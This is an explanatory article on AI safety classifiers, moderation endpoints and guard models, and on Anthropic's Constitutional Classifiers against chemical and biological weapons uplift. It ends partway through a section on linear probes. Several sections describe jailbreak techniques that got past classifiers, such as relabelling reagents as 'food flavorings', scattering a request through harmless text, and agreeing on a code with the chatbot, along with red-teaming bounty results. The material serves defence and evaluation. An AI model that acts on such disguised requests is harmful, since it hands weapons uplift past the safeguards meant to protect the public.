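# Shared classifiers for content moderation and for blocking catastrophic misuse of AI

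## What are input and output classifiers, and what do they block?

An input or output classifier is an AI model that checks what goes into or comes out of another AI model. Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these classifiers. An input classifier judges a user's message before the chatbot answers it, and an output classifier judges the answer, often while the chatbot is still writing it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such classifiers separate safe from unsafe content in a particular risk area and have long been a primary layer of defence for large language models.

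Some classifiers enforce speech policies, such as those on hate and harassment. Others block help with biological, chemical and other weapons that could kill many people. The two uses have different histories, but the underlying technology looks much the same.

### The path of a message

A request is dual-use if it could serve both legitimate work and an attack. For example, a vaccine researcher might well ask a chatbot why a culture of a respiratory virus keeps failing, and so might someone who wants to start an epidemic.

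The input classifier comes first and reads the user's message, sometimes along with other material. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, automated checks on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including stored memories, web search results and files. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

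If no classifier flags the input, the main model begins its answer. Chatbots send answers out piece by piece, so a classifier has to check unfinished text to stop a harmful answer in time. Older output classifiers read only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who evaded them by getting a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked like cooking when read without the question. The paper's remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the preceding conversation and checks again with each new batch of tokens, the word fragments a model writes in.

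Running a capable model over every exchange is expensive, so companies screen in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes one example. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model reasons about where the response falls in a taxonomy, a list of defined harm categories, and blocks the response if it is high-risk. For some uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the patterns of activity inside the main model. When those patterns look dangerous, the system stops sending text to the user, runs a separate check, and then either resumes the answer or ends it. The virus question would probably reach the slower model, and the answer could well be blocked there, since OpenAI lists troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment as an example of the lab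 help it restricts.

What the user then sees depends on the company and the product. The system may block the answer. By default, Fable 5 uses a fallback, handing the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. The user sees a notice and a label showing which model answered. If the user has turned this switching off, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message and try again. Some interventions are less visible. When a classifier suspects that a user wants spam or malware, for example, the system can add instructions to the hidden text that steers the model, as Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes.

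Other consequences apply to the user's account. OpenAI may send an account that crosses certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. It may then move the account to stricter filters, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or ban the user.

The company that built the classifier does not always make these decisions. OpenAI also runs a moderation endpoint, a hosted service that outside developers build into their products to score text or images against a fixed list of harm categories. OpenAI tells those developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies rather than as automatic blocks, so one site might hide a post that another would leave up at the same score.

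### Classifiers and trained refusals

A blocked answer and a refusal can look the same to a user, but different parts of the system produce them. The company trains the main model to decline certain requests, and the model writes the refusal itself. The model can also be trained to give a partial answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes "safe-completions", in which the model helps at a general level and leaves out the detail that would make an answer dangerous. A classifier cannot do this, because it only returns a score or a verdict, which another part of the system has to act on.

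Developers add classifiers to models already trained to refuse harmful requests mainly because jailbreaks can defeat that training. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most requests in a domain. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model had only its refusal training, 86% of them succeeded. Adding input and output classifiers cut that to 4.4%, which means the classifiers stopped about 95% of the jailbreaks that the training had let through.

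That model dates from October 2024, and trained refusals have improved a great deal since. In OpenAI's tests on a set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% without its classifiers. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI had the prompts written specifically to beat its past models. Does a model this robust still need classifiers?

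OpenAI uses both trained refusals and classifiers, which blocks more attacks as long as the two layers fail on different messages. If refusals miss 3 attacks in 100, classifiers miss 5 in 100, and their misses are unrelated, 3 attacks in 2,000 get through both. But if the same tricks fool both layers, 3 in 100 still get through, and the classifiers add nothing. OpenAI therefore trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them, the term used in its system card. Layering safeguards in this way is called defence in depth. The International AI Safety Report (2025), from a project chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers adopting it to limit the damage when any single safeguard fails.

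Classifiers also have practical advantages. A company can change a classifier without releasing a new model. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. A company can also lift a classifier for particular people. Anthropic gives some users it has vetted by hand access to models whose output these classifiers do not restrict. Such programmes are called trusted access. Trained behaviour is becoming adjustable too, though. OpenAI trained Astra with a stricter refusal setting that it can turn on for accounts it considers risky.

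### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

A classifier usually scores how likely a text is to belong to some category, commonly on a scale from 0 to 1. The company picks a threshold, and the system blocks, reroutes or sends to review any text that scores above it.

An email spam filter works in the same way. Say that 1,000 emails arrive and 50 of them are spam. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter flags 60 emails, of which 45 really are spam. The other 15 are false positives, harmless content that the classifier flags: an invoice, perhaps, or a letter from an aunt. Five spam emails reach the inbox, and these are missed cases, or false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved the flag, here 45 out of 60. Recall is the share of the real spam that the filter caught, here 45 out of 50. Now raise the threshold to 0.9:

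| Threshold | Emails flagged | Spam caught | False positives | Missed cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 5 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 32 | 30 | 2 | 20 | 94% | 60% |

Loosening a spam filter's threshold so that an aunt's letter gets through also lets in a lot more spam. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and reducing both requires a better classifier.

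Screening in stages makes use of this trade-off. An early screen can have high recall and low precision, because a flag at that stage only sends the exchange on for a closer look. Cunningham and colleagues built one system whose early screen passed on about a tenth of all traffic. A false positive at the final stage denies a user an answer, so the researchers chose a flag rate they could tolerate and set the threshold to match it. Used on its own, the final classifier would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges.

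High precision is hard to achieve when harmful conversations are rare, and even a classifier that flags very little traffic can be wrong nearly every time it flags something. The finished system in Cunningham and colleagues' paper flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or one conversation in 2,000. Suppose, for illustration, that ten in a million conversations come from people who want real help with a weapon. The system would flag about 500 of the million, so even if it caught all ten, its precision would be 2%.

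How often a classifier is wrong also depends on what counts as a mistake. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope the company has set, and for Fable 5 that scope deliberately includes dual-use biology. When the vaccine researcher with the failing virus culture gets a fallback, the classifier is working as Anthropic intended, though the researcher may consider it a mistake.

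### Two jobs

The older use of these classifiers is enforcing rules about speech. Social media companies set up trust-and-safety teams to write rules on what people may post and to remove posts that broke them, at first largely by hand and then increasingly with classifiers. AI companies adopted much of this practice, and the two fields still overlap. For example, the early testers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that applies whatever written policy a developer gives it, included trust-and-safety specialists at the chat platform Discord.

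The definitions resemble those in social networks' rules. OpenAI's moderation endpoint labels text as hate if it expresses or encourages hatred of people based on race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, caste, gender, sexual orientation or disability. The harassment category covers harassing language towards any target. OpenAI gives the example of hateful content about chess players, which counts as harassment rather than hate because chess players are not a protected group. The endpoint's other categories cover sexual content, self-harm, violence and illicit acts.

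A post on a social network goes out to other people, some of whom may be its targets, while a chatbot's answer goes at first only to the person who asked for it.

Blocking catastrophic misuse has a separate origin in AI companies' frontier safety policies, which commit a company in advance to stronger safeguards once its models reach certain abilities. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that reaches a given capability threshold requires a higher standard of protection. The ability that first drove Anthropic's work on classifiers was help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for biology, where the concern is a novice working with a known pathogen, and a "Critical" level, where the concern is an expert trying to create a new one. The framework also covers cyberattacks.

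Content moderation and blocking catastrophic misuse deal with different kinds of harm. In hate speech, the expression itself is harmful. A slur hurts its target when they read it, whether or not the same slur was already available elsewhere. A protocol for growing a pathogen may contain no offensive words, but it is dangerous because of what a reader could do with it. The term for this is uplift, which means help from an AI model that makes a harmful act easier than it would be with other sources. Uplift depends heavily on what is already available elsewhere, so a chatbot adds little by repeating an answer that is in every textbook.

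Falling back to a weaker model makes sense for a virology question if the worry is uplift, since the weaker model can provide less of it. It doesn't help with a racist joke, which is just as racist when it comes from a less capable model. The harm from a single missed response also differs. A threatening message does harm the first time somebody reads it. OpenAI is less concerned about one response getting past one layer of its biology defences, because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps.

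Uplift also depends on who receives it, which the text may not reveal. Scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril, another of Anthropic's examples, came out of research on the toxic components of snake venom. The same laboratory advice can help one reader develop a medicine and bring another closer to building a weapon, which is the reason for vetting users as well as filtering text. Context matters for speech as well, since a historian may need to quote a slur, but there the question is usually how the words are being used and less often who is reading them.

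Content moderation and misuse prevention overlap somewhat. OpenAI's moderation categories include hate and harassment, but also instructions for self-harm and advice on committing illicit acts, such as shoplifting. The last two categories concern what a reader could do, though on a small scale.

The combination became a political issue because the same few companies use similar tools in the same products to decide both which opinions a chatbot may express and which knowledge it will withhold. Critics who already distrusted social media moderation came to see the weapons filters as another form of it, and they call both censorship.

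## How do moderation endpoints and guard models work?

Instead of building their own classifier, developers who want to filter a chatbot can send each message to a moderation endpoint, which returns scores, or download a guard model, which is a language model trained to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Either way, they usually get categories that someone else defined. If one category covers both weapons instructions and violent fiction, developers can't easily block one and allow the other.

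### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

OpenAI's endpoint goes back to a classifier that Markov, Zhang and colleagues described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022). Their taxonomy had five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. They graded the first three by severity. In the hate category, for example, the most serious grade covered content that threatens people or calls for violence, and a lower grade covered derogatory stereotypes. The policy allowed neutral mentions of a group, as well as hate speech quoted in order to comment on it. The taxonomy had no category for advice on committing crimes.

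The main practical problem was that violations are rare. In a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats. Labelling 10,000 random prompts would yield about four examples of self-harm and one or two of hateful threats, far too few to train on.

Markov and colleagues addressed this with active learning, in which the current version of a classifier helps choose the examples that people label next. The classifier scored a large volume of real traffic. Human annotators then labelled random prompts, prompts with high scores, and those with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. This method found up to 22 times as many undesired examples. For categories that were still short of data, the researchers used GPT-3 to write artificial examples. They used other artificial examples to reduce a bias against text that merely named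 a demographic group.

People also disagree about what counts as hateful or harassing. When the labelling instructions were vague, annotators relied on their own judgment and labelled inconsistently, so the team held regular sessions to settle borderline cases and rewrote the instructions. Because the classifier learned the policy only from these labels, changing the policy later would mean relabelling examples and retraining.

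The current model accepts images as well as text and has 13 categories. OpenAI lists them as:

- harassment, and harassment that threatens violence
- hate, and hate that threatens violence
- illicit, and illicit/violent
- self-harm, the intent to self-harm, and instructions for self-harm
- sexual content, and sexual content involving minors
- violence, and graphic violence

The endpoint returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. The score represents the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category, not the content's severity. A mild but obvious insult could score 0.95 for harassment, while a veiled threat could score 0.6. In an example from OpenAI, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence.

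The two illicit categories are the main departure from the 2022 list. "Illicit" covers advice or instructions on how to commit illicit acts, and "illicit/violent" covers such content when it also refers to violence or obtaining a weapon. OpenAI has no separate category for CBRN weapons. Requests for help making a nerve agent and for help buying a handgun illegally would both fit best under illicit/violent, so a developer who sees a score of 0.9 in that category can't tell which of the two it was. In its own products, OpenAI uses separate classifiers for biology and chemistry.

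The endpoint has other gaps that would matter more for weapons than for insults. The two illicit categories work only on text, so a photograph of written instructions scores 0 in both if it is submitted without text. When a developer requests scores along with a streamed answer, the scores arrive after the answer is finished. That is soon enough to delete an abusive message, but a user may already have read instructions for making a weapon.

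Accuracy varies a good deal between categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly a classifier's average precision as the threshold moves from strict to loose. A perfect classifier would score 1. The model scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.790 for hate, 0.747 for illicit, 0.725 for illicit/violent and 0.637 for threatening harassment. These tests date from September 2024, and the measure tends to be lower for categories with few examples, so the ranking is only a rough guide. Still, there is no sign that the model detects instructions for wrongdoing (the two illicit categories) better than it detects hate.

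### Llama Guard

Llama Guard is a series of guard models from Meta that developers can download and run. Inan, Upasani and colleagues introduced the first version in *Llama Guard* (2023). They mainly criticized existing moderation tools, including OpenAI's endpoint, for enforcing fixed policies and not distinguishing between the user and the chatbot. Users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly provide it, so judging a question is a different task from judging an answer.

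Their solution was to take an ordinary language model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and train it to answer a standard question about safety. The list of harm categories is part of the question. Meta publishes the current template, which works like this:

1. An opening sentence tells the model whether to check the user's messages or the chatbot's.
2. The list of unsafe categories follows, each with a code such as S9 or S10. The developer can include just the names or add a full description of each.
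3. Then comes the conversation. To check a user's message, the developer leaves out the chatbot's reply. To check a reply, the developer includes the user's message as well, since it provides context.
4. The closing instructions ask for a verdict on the last message only. The first line must be "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line must list the codes of the violated categories.

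When Llama Guard checks a reply, it works as an exchange classifier. Inan and colleagues illustrate the difference between checking a prompt and checking a reply with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe and falls under criminal planning.

Llama Guard's verdict is a word, but developers usually want a score so that they can set a threshold. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Llama Guard's reply has to begin with "safe" or "unsafe", so the probability it assigns to "unsafe" serves as the score.

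That score applies to the whole list of categories. To get a score for hate alone, the developer has to run the model with hate as the only category. Getting separate scores for 14 categories therefore takes 14 runs, whereas OpenAI's endpoint returns all its scores in one response.

Inan and colleagues trained the model to flag only text that violates a category on the list, rather than anything that looks harmful. In some training examples, they removed categories that the text did not violate. In others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". For example, a violent threat was labelled "safe" when violence was not on the list. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise them.

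The first version had six categories. Biological agents and chemical weapons fell under "Guns & Illegal Weapons", together with firearms and explosives. Only 166 of the labelled prompts were in that category, compared with 1,750 for violence and hate.

Meta has since moved Llama Guard to newer base models. Llama Guard 2 had 8 billion parameters and was related to Llama 3, according to OpenRouter's *LlamaGuard 2 8B*. Llama Guard 3 came in a text version, a larger version that also handled images, and a 1-billion-parameter version for phones and other small devices. Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, handles text and images in a single 12-billion-parameter model. The website Tech Jacks Solutions still listed it as the current release in mid-2026.

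### Weapons, hate and elections on one list

Llama Guard 4 has 14 categories. Thirteen follow the safety taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for AI benchmarks, and Meta added one for attempts to abuse the tools with which a chatbot runs code. The model card that NVIDIA hosts gives the definitions. Three of them are especially relevant to the dispute over censorship:

- **Indiscriminate Weapons (S9)** covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse the creation of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or of high-yield explosives such as cluster munitions.
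- **Hate (S10)** covers responses that demean or dehumanize people because of characteristics such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation.
- **Elections (S13)** covers factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes, such as when, where and how to vote.

One model assigns all three labels. It reads the message once, and the first token of its output gives the score, whether the message is about anthrax or gives a wrong polling date.

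The elections category does not cover opinions about a candidate, however extreme, or false claims about a candidate's record, although such claims could count as defamation (S5). Guard models are also poorly suited to judging this category. Meta warns that elections, defamation and intellectual property may require up-to-date facts, and the training data of a model finished in 2025 would not include a polling station's move in 2026.

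The boundaries between labels can also be loose. In the card's sample code, a user asks how to make a bomb, and the model returns "unsafe" and S9. The user doesn't mention a high-yield weapon, and a pipe bomb would seem to fit better under violent crimes.

Because the categories are ordinary text in the prompt, a developer can delete or rewrite them. Deleting every line except S9 would leave a filter for mass-casualty weapons that is supposed to ignore hate and elections. Rewriting a line changes what the label covers. For example, the description of hate in Meta's prompt guide, unlike the one on the model card, rules out content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes". A joke that relies on a national stereotype without demeaning anyone would break the rule in the prompt guide but arguably not the one on the model card.

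In Meta's published tests on English text, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. These figures are averages that give equal weight to categories S1 through S13, so the weapons-only filter could do much better or much worse. A chatbot that blocked 11% of its harmless answers would be very annoying to use, though Meta's test set probably contains more borderline cases than ordinary traffic does.

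### How other taxonomies divide up harm

Qwen3Guard, from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, has nine categories and three possible verdicts (safe, controversial and unsafe). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. To find such content, the team trained a strict model and a lenient one by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples, then labeled text controversial where the two disagreed. Developers can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or loose mode, which treats it as safe.

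Results from the two modes show how much the meaning of "safe" depends on who is labelling. The usual measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A spam filter with 75% precision and 90% recall, for example, has an F1 of 82%. On Aegis, a public set of prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model gets 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On ToxicChat, a set of real queries to a chatbot, it gets 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. The same model scores higher in the mode whose policy more closely matches that of the people who labelled the benchmark.

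Differences in policy make rankings of guard models hard to interpret. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) reports F1 scores for detecting harmful text prompts, averaged across many benchmarks. Llama Guard 4 scored 62.8%, Google's ShieldGemma 27B scored 71.4%, and Qwen3Guard 8B in loose mode scored 84.2%. Some of that gap is surely real, since Llama Guard 4 is the weakest of the three by a wide margin. But some of it must come from the differences in policy, which Meta gives as its reason for publishing no comparisons with competitors.

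Qwen3Guard's "Politically Sensitive Topics" category has a fairly narrow written definition. It covers deliberately creating or spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, when that information could deceive the public or cause social harm. Under this definition, a plain question about a politician should not be flagged.

A guard model can flag text that a developer would not expect it to flag from reading its definitions. *TWGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard model for Taiwanese users, examined the 21 false positives that Qwen3Guard produced in strict mode on the paper's own test data. Eighteen involved politics, and many of these were general discussions of public figures with no harmful intent. The sample is small, and the data was labelled by Taiwanese norms. Alibaba, which developed Qwen3Guard, is subject to Chinese content rules,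 but these cases don't show whether the rules influenced the model. If they did, one possible route is the training labels, many of which came from other Qwen models.

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model with only 0.3 billion parameters. Most guard models write out their verdict one token at a time, but GLiGuard scores all its labels at once, which makes it up to 16 times faster than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. It has 14 categories, including a catch-all "Other". By default, it classifies a message as unsafe if it assigns any harm category, even if its separate safe-or-unsafe check passed the message.

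The table shows where each taxonomy places the three kinds of content. If a taxonomy has no category that mentions biological weapons, the table lists the closest match.

| Taxonomy | Categories | Help making a biological weapon | Hate speech | Politics and elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's endpoint | 13 | Illicit/violent | Hate; hate/threatening | None |
| Llama Guard 1 (2023) | 6 | Guns & Illegal Weapons | Violence & Hate | None |
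| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | 14 | Indiscriminate Weapons | Hate | Elections |
| Qwen3Guard (2025) | 9 | Violent | Unethical Acts | Politically Sensitive Topics |
| GLiGuard (2026) | 14 | Violence & Weapons | Hate & Discrimination | Political Manipulation; Misinformation |

Only Llama Guard 4 has a separate label for mass-casualty weapons. In Qwen3Guard, the category that covers instructions for making weapons also covers depictions of violence, so a bomb recipe and a battle scene can get the same label. Qwen3Guard puts hate speech in an even broader category, along with insults, defamation, stereotypes and "misinformation regarding ethics". The first Llama Guard combined violence with hate, so a threat against a stranger and a racial slur got the same code.

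ShieldGemma is missing from the table because it answers with a single "yes" or "no" token and doesn't list categories. Its results also show how much a guard model's performance can vary between datasets. In Zaratiana and colleagues' comparison, the 27-billion-parameter version gets an F1 of 80.5% on the moderation data that OpenAI released in 2022, close to the best of the models they tested. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing a model's defences, it gets 57.3%, while Qwen3Guard gets 100%.

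### Classifiers that read a written policy

No single taxonomy will suit every product. As Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) points out, a tool for security researchers can accept text that a mental-health service ought to block. A policy-conditioned classifier handles this by applying a written policy supplied at the time of use, with no retraining. Llama Guard is partly policy-conditioned, since developers can rewrite its category descriptions, but it was trained mainly on one taxonomy. Newer models are built to take a different policy each time.

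OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is the best-documented example. It takes a policy and a text to judge, which OpenAI calls "bring your own policy", and writes out its reasoning before giving a label. Developers can read the reasoning and choose how much the model does, trading accuracy against speed. Anyone can download the model, which comes in two sizes, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters.

Suppose a user sends this message: "How did the cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack make its sarin?" Sarin is a nerve agent. A website for history teachers has written this policy:

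> Allow questions about past attacks, including how the attackers made or obtained their weapons. Flag a message only if it asks for quantities, equipment or reaction steps.

A general-purpose chatbot has a stricter one:

> Flag any question about how to produce a chemical weapon, including questions about historical cases.

A classifier that applied both policies correctly would pass the message for the history site and flag it for the chatbot, and the flag would not be a false positive, because the chatbot's policy calls for it. The history site would still want to check the answer, which could easily contain the reaction steps that its policy forbids. The same copy of the model could then check the next message against a policy on hate speech.

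OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by further training its gpt-oss models to reason from a policy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) states that this training included no additional data on biology or cybersecurity. When the model decides whether a laboratory protocol breaks a policy on pathogens, it therefore has to rely on whatever biology gpt-oss had already learned.

OpenAI's hardest test gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The results were:

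| Model | All labels correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

These percentages understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. A model that got each of five policies right 86% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. Comparing these models with the original gpt-oss models is more informative. The additional training improved the larger model by about 14 percentage points, enough to overtake GPT-5, which was OpenAI's leading model a few months earlier.

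On simpler tests, the advantage mostly disappears. Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard have an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data, compared with 80.4% for the larger gpt-oss model. On ToxicChat, both sizes do slightly worse than GPT-5.

The visible reasoning is useful for debugging a policy, but it doesn't prove why the model reached a verdict. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain made-up content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given.

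One of the two limitations OpenAI reports is that reasoning about every message takes a lot of time and computing power, which makes the model hard to use across a whole platform. In its own products, OpenAI runs faster classifiers first and sends the Safety Reasoner only what they pass on. Sometimes OpenAI also runs the Safety Reasoner in the background while the user is already reading, and steps in afterwards if there is a problem.

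Mistral has tried to bring the cost down. Its Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter model from August 2026, doesn't reason at all. The developer writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the model produces a single token. As Mistral's technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), sets out, the score comes from the model's raw values for the two possible answers, *z*(yes) and *z*(no):

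score = e^z(yes) / (e^z(yes) + e^z(no))

If *z*(yes) is 2 and *z*(no) is 0, the score is 0.88, and Shieldstral flags anything above 0.5 by default.

A small model like this could easily learn to answer "yes" to anything unpleasant, whatever the question. To prevent that, Mistral had a language model rewrite harmless sentences so that they broke one rule but not a closely related one. It then trained Shieldstral on each text with both questions, where the correct answer was "yes" for the broken rule and "no" for the other. Mistral tested the model in a similar way. For example, the correct answer for a text about a kidnapping is "no" when the question is whether it describes deliberate physical harm.

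This works well on standard benchmarks. According to Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, the model gets an F1 of 84.1% on ToxicChat, against 79.8% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, and 81.4% on OpenAI's moderation data, against 84.0%. But on policies it had not seen in training, Shieldstral did worse than the two models in Mistral's comparison that reason before they answer, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*. New policies are the main reason to want such a classifier, so this is a real drawback of skipping the reasoning.

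For developers who want both approaches, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) combines them in one model. In its standard mode, the model checks text against a fixed taxonomy. In its custom mode, it reads the developer's policy and can write brief reasoning before the verdict.

The other limitation OpenAI reports is that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard reasoning from the policy alone. OpenAI suggests that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. Help with biological weapons is a clear candidate, because the difference between a vaccine protocol and a dangerous one can be a technical detail that a page of written policy doesn't cover.

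## How do classifiers against weapons uplift work?

A dedicated classifier needs many labelled examples, which are hard to get for weapons. OpenAI's researchers could find hateful threats by searching real traffic, but a company can't count on finding many genuine requests for help with a nerve agent, and it wouldn't want contractors to write correct answers to them. Anthropic instead has language models write the examples from a set of rules. It calls the rules a constitution and the filters trained on the examples Constitutional Classifiers.

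Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who built the first version, worried mainly about people who lack expertise and want a chatbot to supply it. These people can't check the answers, so the chatbot has to be reliable, and it has to help in detail with most of the steps. Only a universal jailbreak would give them that kind of help, so the researchers judged their system by whether anyone could find one.

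### Training on invented examples

The constitution consists of a list of harmful topics and a list of harmless ones. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring, purifying and scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. The harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry, describing household chemicals and naming common medications. The harmless list is meant to limit false positives, because a classifier trained using only the harmful list would be likely to treat a question about bleach like one about sarin.

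Anthropic turns the lists into training data in several steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has had no training in refusing harmful requests, writes queries for each category, followed by harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any answers that turned out to be refusals.
3. Automated tools multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
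4. The helpful-only model invents new attacks, including some that run over many messages.
5. The researchers add a pool of harmless queries from contractors.

They then train two classifiers on this material, both starting from existing language models. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and predicts a verdict as its next token, much as Llama Guard does. It also learns to block prompts in which the user tries to agree on a code with the chatbot. The output classifier isn't given the prompt, so it could miss an answer written in that code.

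After each token the chatbot writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the system stops sending text. In training, every partial answer gets the label of the complete one. Sharma and colleagues got better results when the classifier kept its highest score so far instead of starting over at each token. This also matches how the system is used, since harmless text later in an answer can't undo a decision to cut it off.

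### Early tests

In the first test, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak for a prototype. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons. Some extracted harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One entry looked like a success, but the researchers traced it to a bug that let the system keep sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer.

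The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable, so this result showed only that a very strict filter is hard to get past. A revised version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38% of production traffic. That increase in refusals, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a model guarded by classifiers online for a week and invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. The safeguards withstood these attempts for five days. By the end of the week, four participants had answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

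Anthropic argued that the demo was easier to beat than a deployed system. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have patched them in a deployed system. Both points are fair, but a determined group could spend much longer than a week on the problem and wouldn't report what it found.

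### Exchange classifiers and cascades

Many of the successful attacks relied on disguise. In later testing, Cunningham and colleagues found two general kinds of attack that got past the 2025 design. In one, the attacker scatters a request through harmless text and has the model piece it together. In the other, the model disguises its answer so that it looks harmless on its own.

Models reason less well when they have to use disguises. The researchers tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. A weapons protocol that an amateur got this way would have a good chance of being wrong. But because one attack reduced accuracy much less than the other, the researchers worried that someone could find a disguise that reduces it even less.

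Exchange classifiers make such disguises harder to maintain. Cunningham and colleagues built one without training a classifier specially for the purpose, by running an ordinary input classifier past the end of the prompt and into the answer.

A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate is less than half as high, but the numbers are small. At the separate classifiers' rate, testers would have found about four in 226,000 attempts.

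The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced, since a larger model had to read every answer. The researchers therefore put a smaller classifier in front of it, about a third of the size, which reads everything and passes on roughly 10% of traffic. For every 100 exchanges, this cascade does about as much work as 43 readings by the large model, instead of 100. The small model's work is equivalent to about 33 of those readings, and the large model does the other 10. Together with newer base models and more efficient software, the cascade reduced the cost to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's.

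The cascade was about as hard to break as the exchange classifier alone. No one in the paid testing programme found a universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues disclose this only in a footnote, but it affects how far readers can rely on the paid programme's results.

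### Linear probes

The largest saving came from reusing work that the main model had already done. To produce each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations, one list for each layer of the network. These partly reflect what the text so far means, and the system normally discards them. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads the activations instead of the text:

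p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

- **p_t** is the probability that the exchange is harmful, judging by everything up to token t.
- **ψ_t** (psi) is the list of activations at token t. Cunningham and colleagues joined the lists from all the layers into one.
- **W** is a list of weights, one for each activation. W · ψ_t means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.
- **b** is a constant that shifts the total up or down. The probe learns W and b in training.
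- **σ** is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any total z into a probability. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, 4 becomes 0.98 and −4 becomes 0.02.

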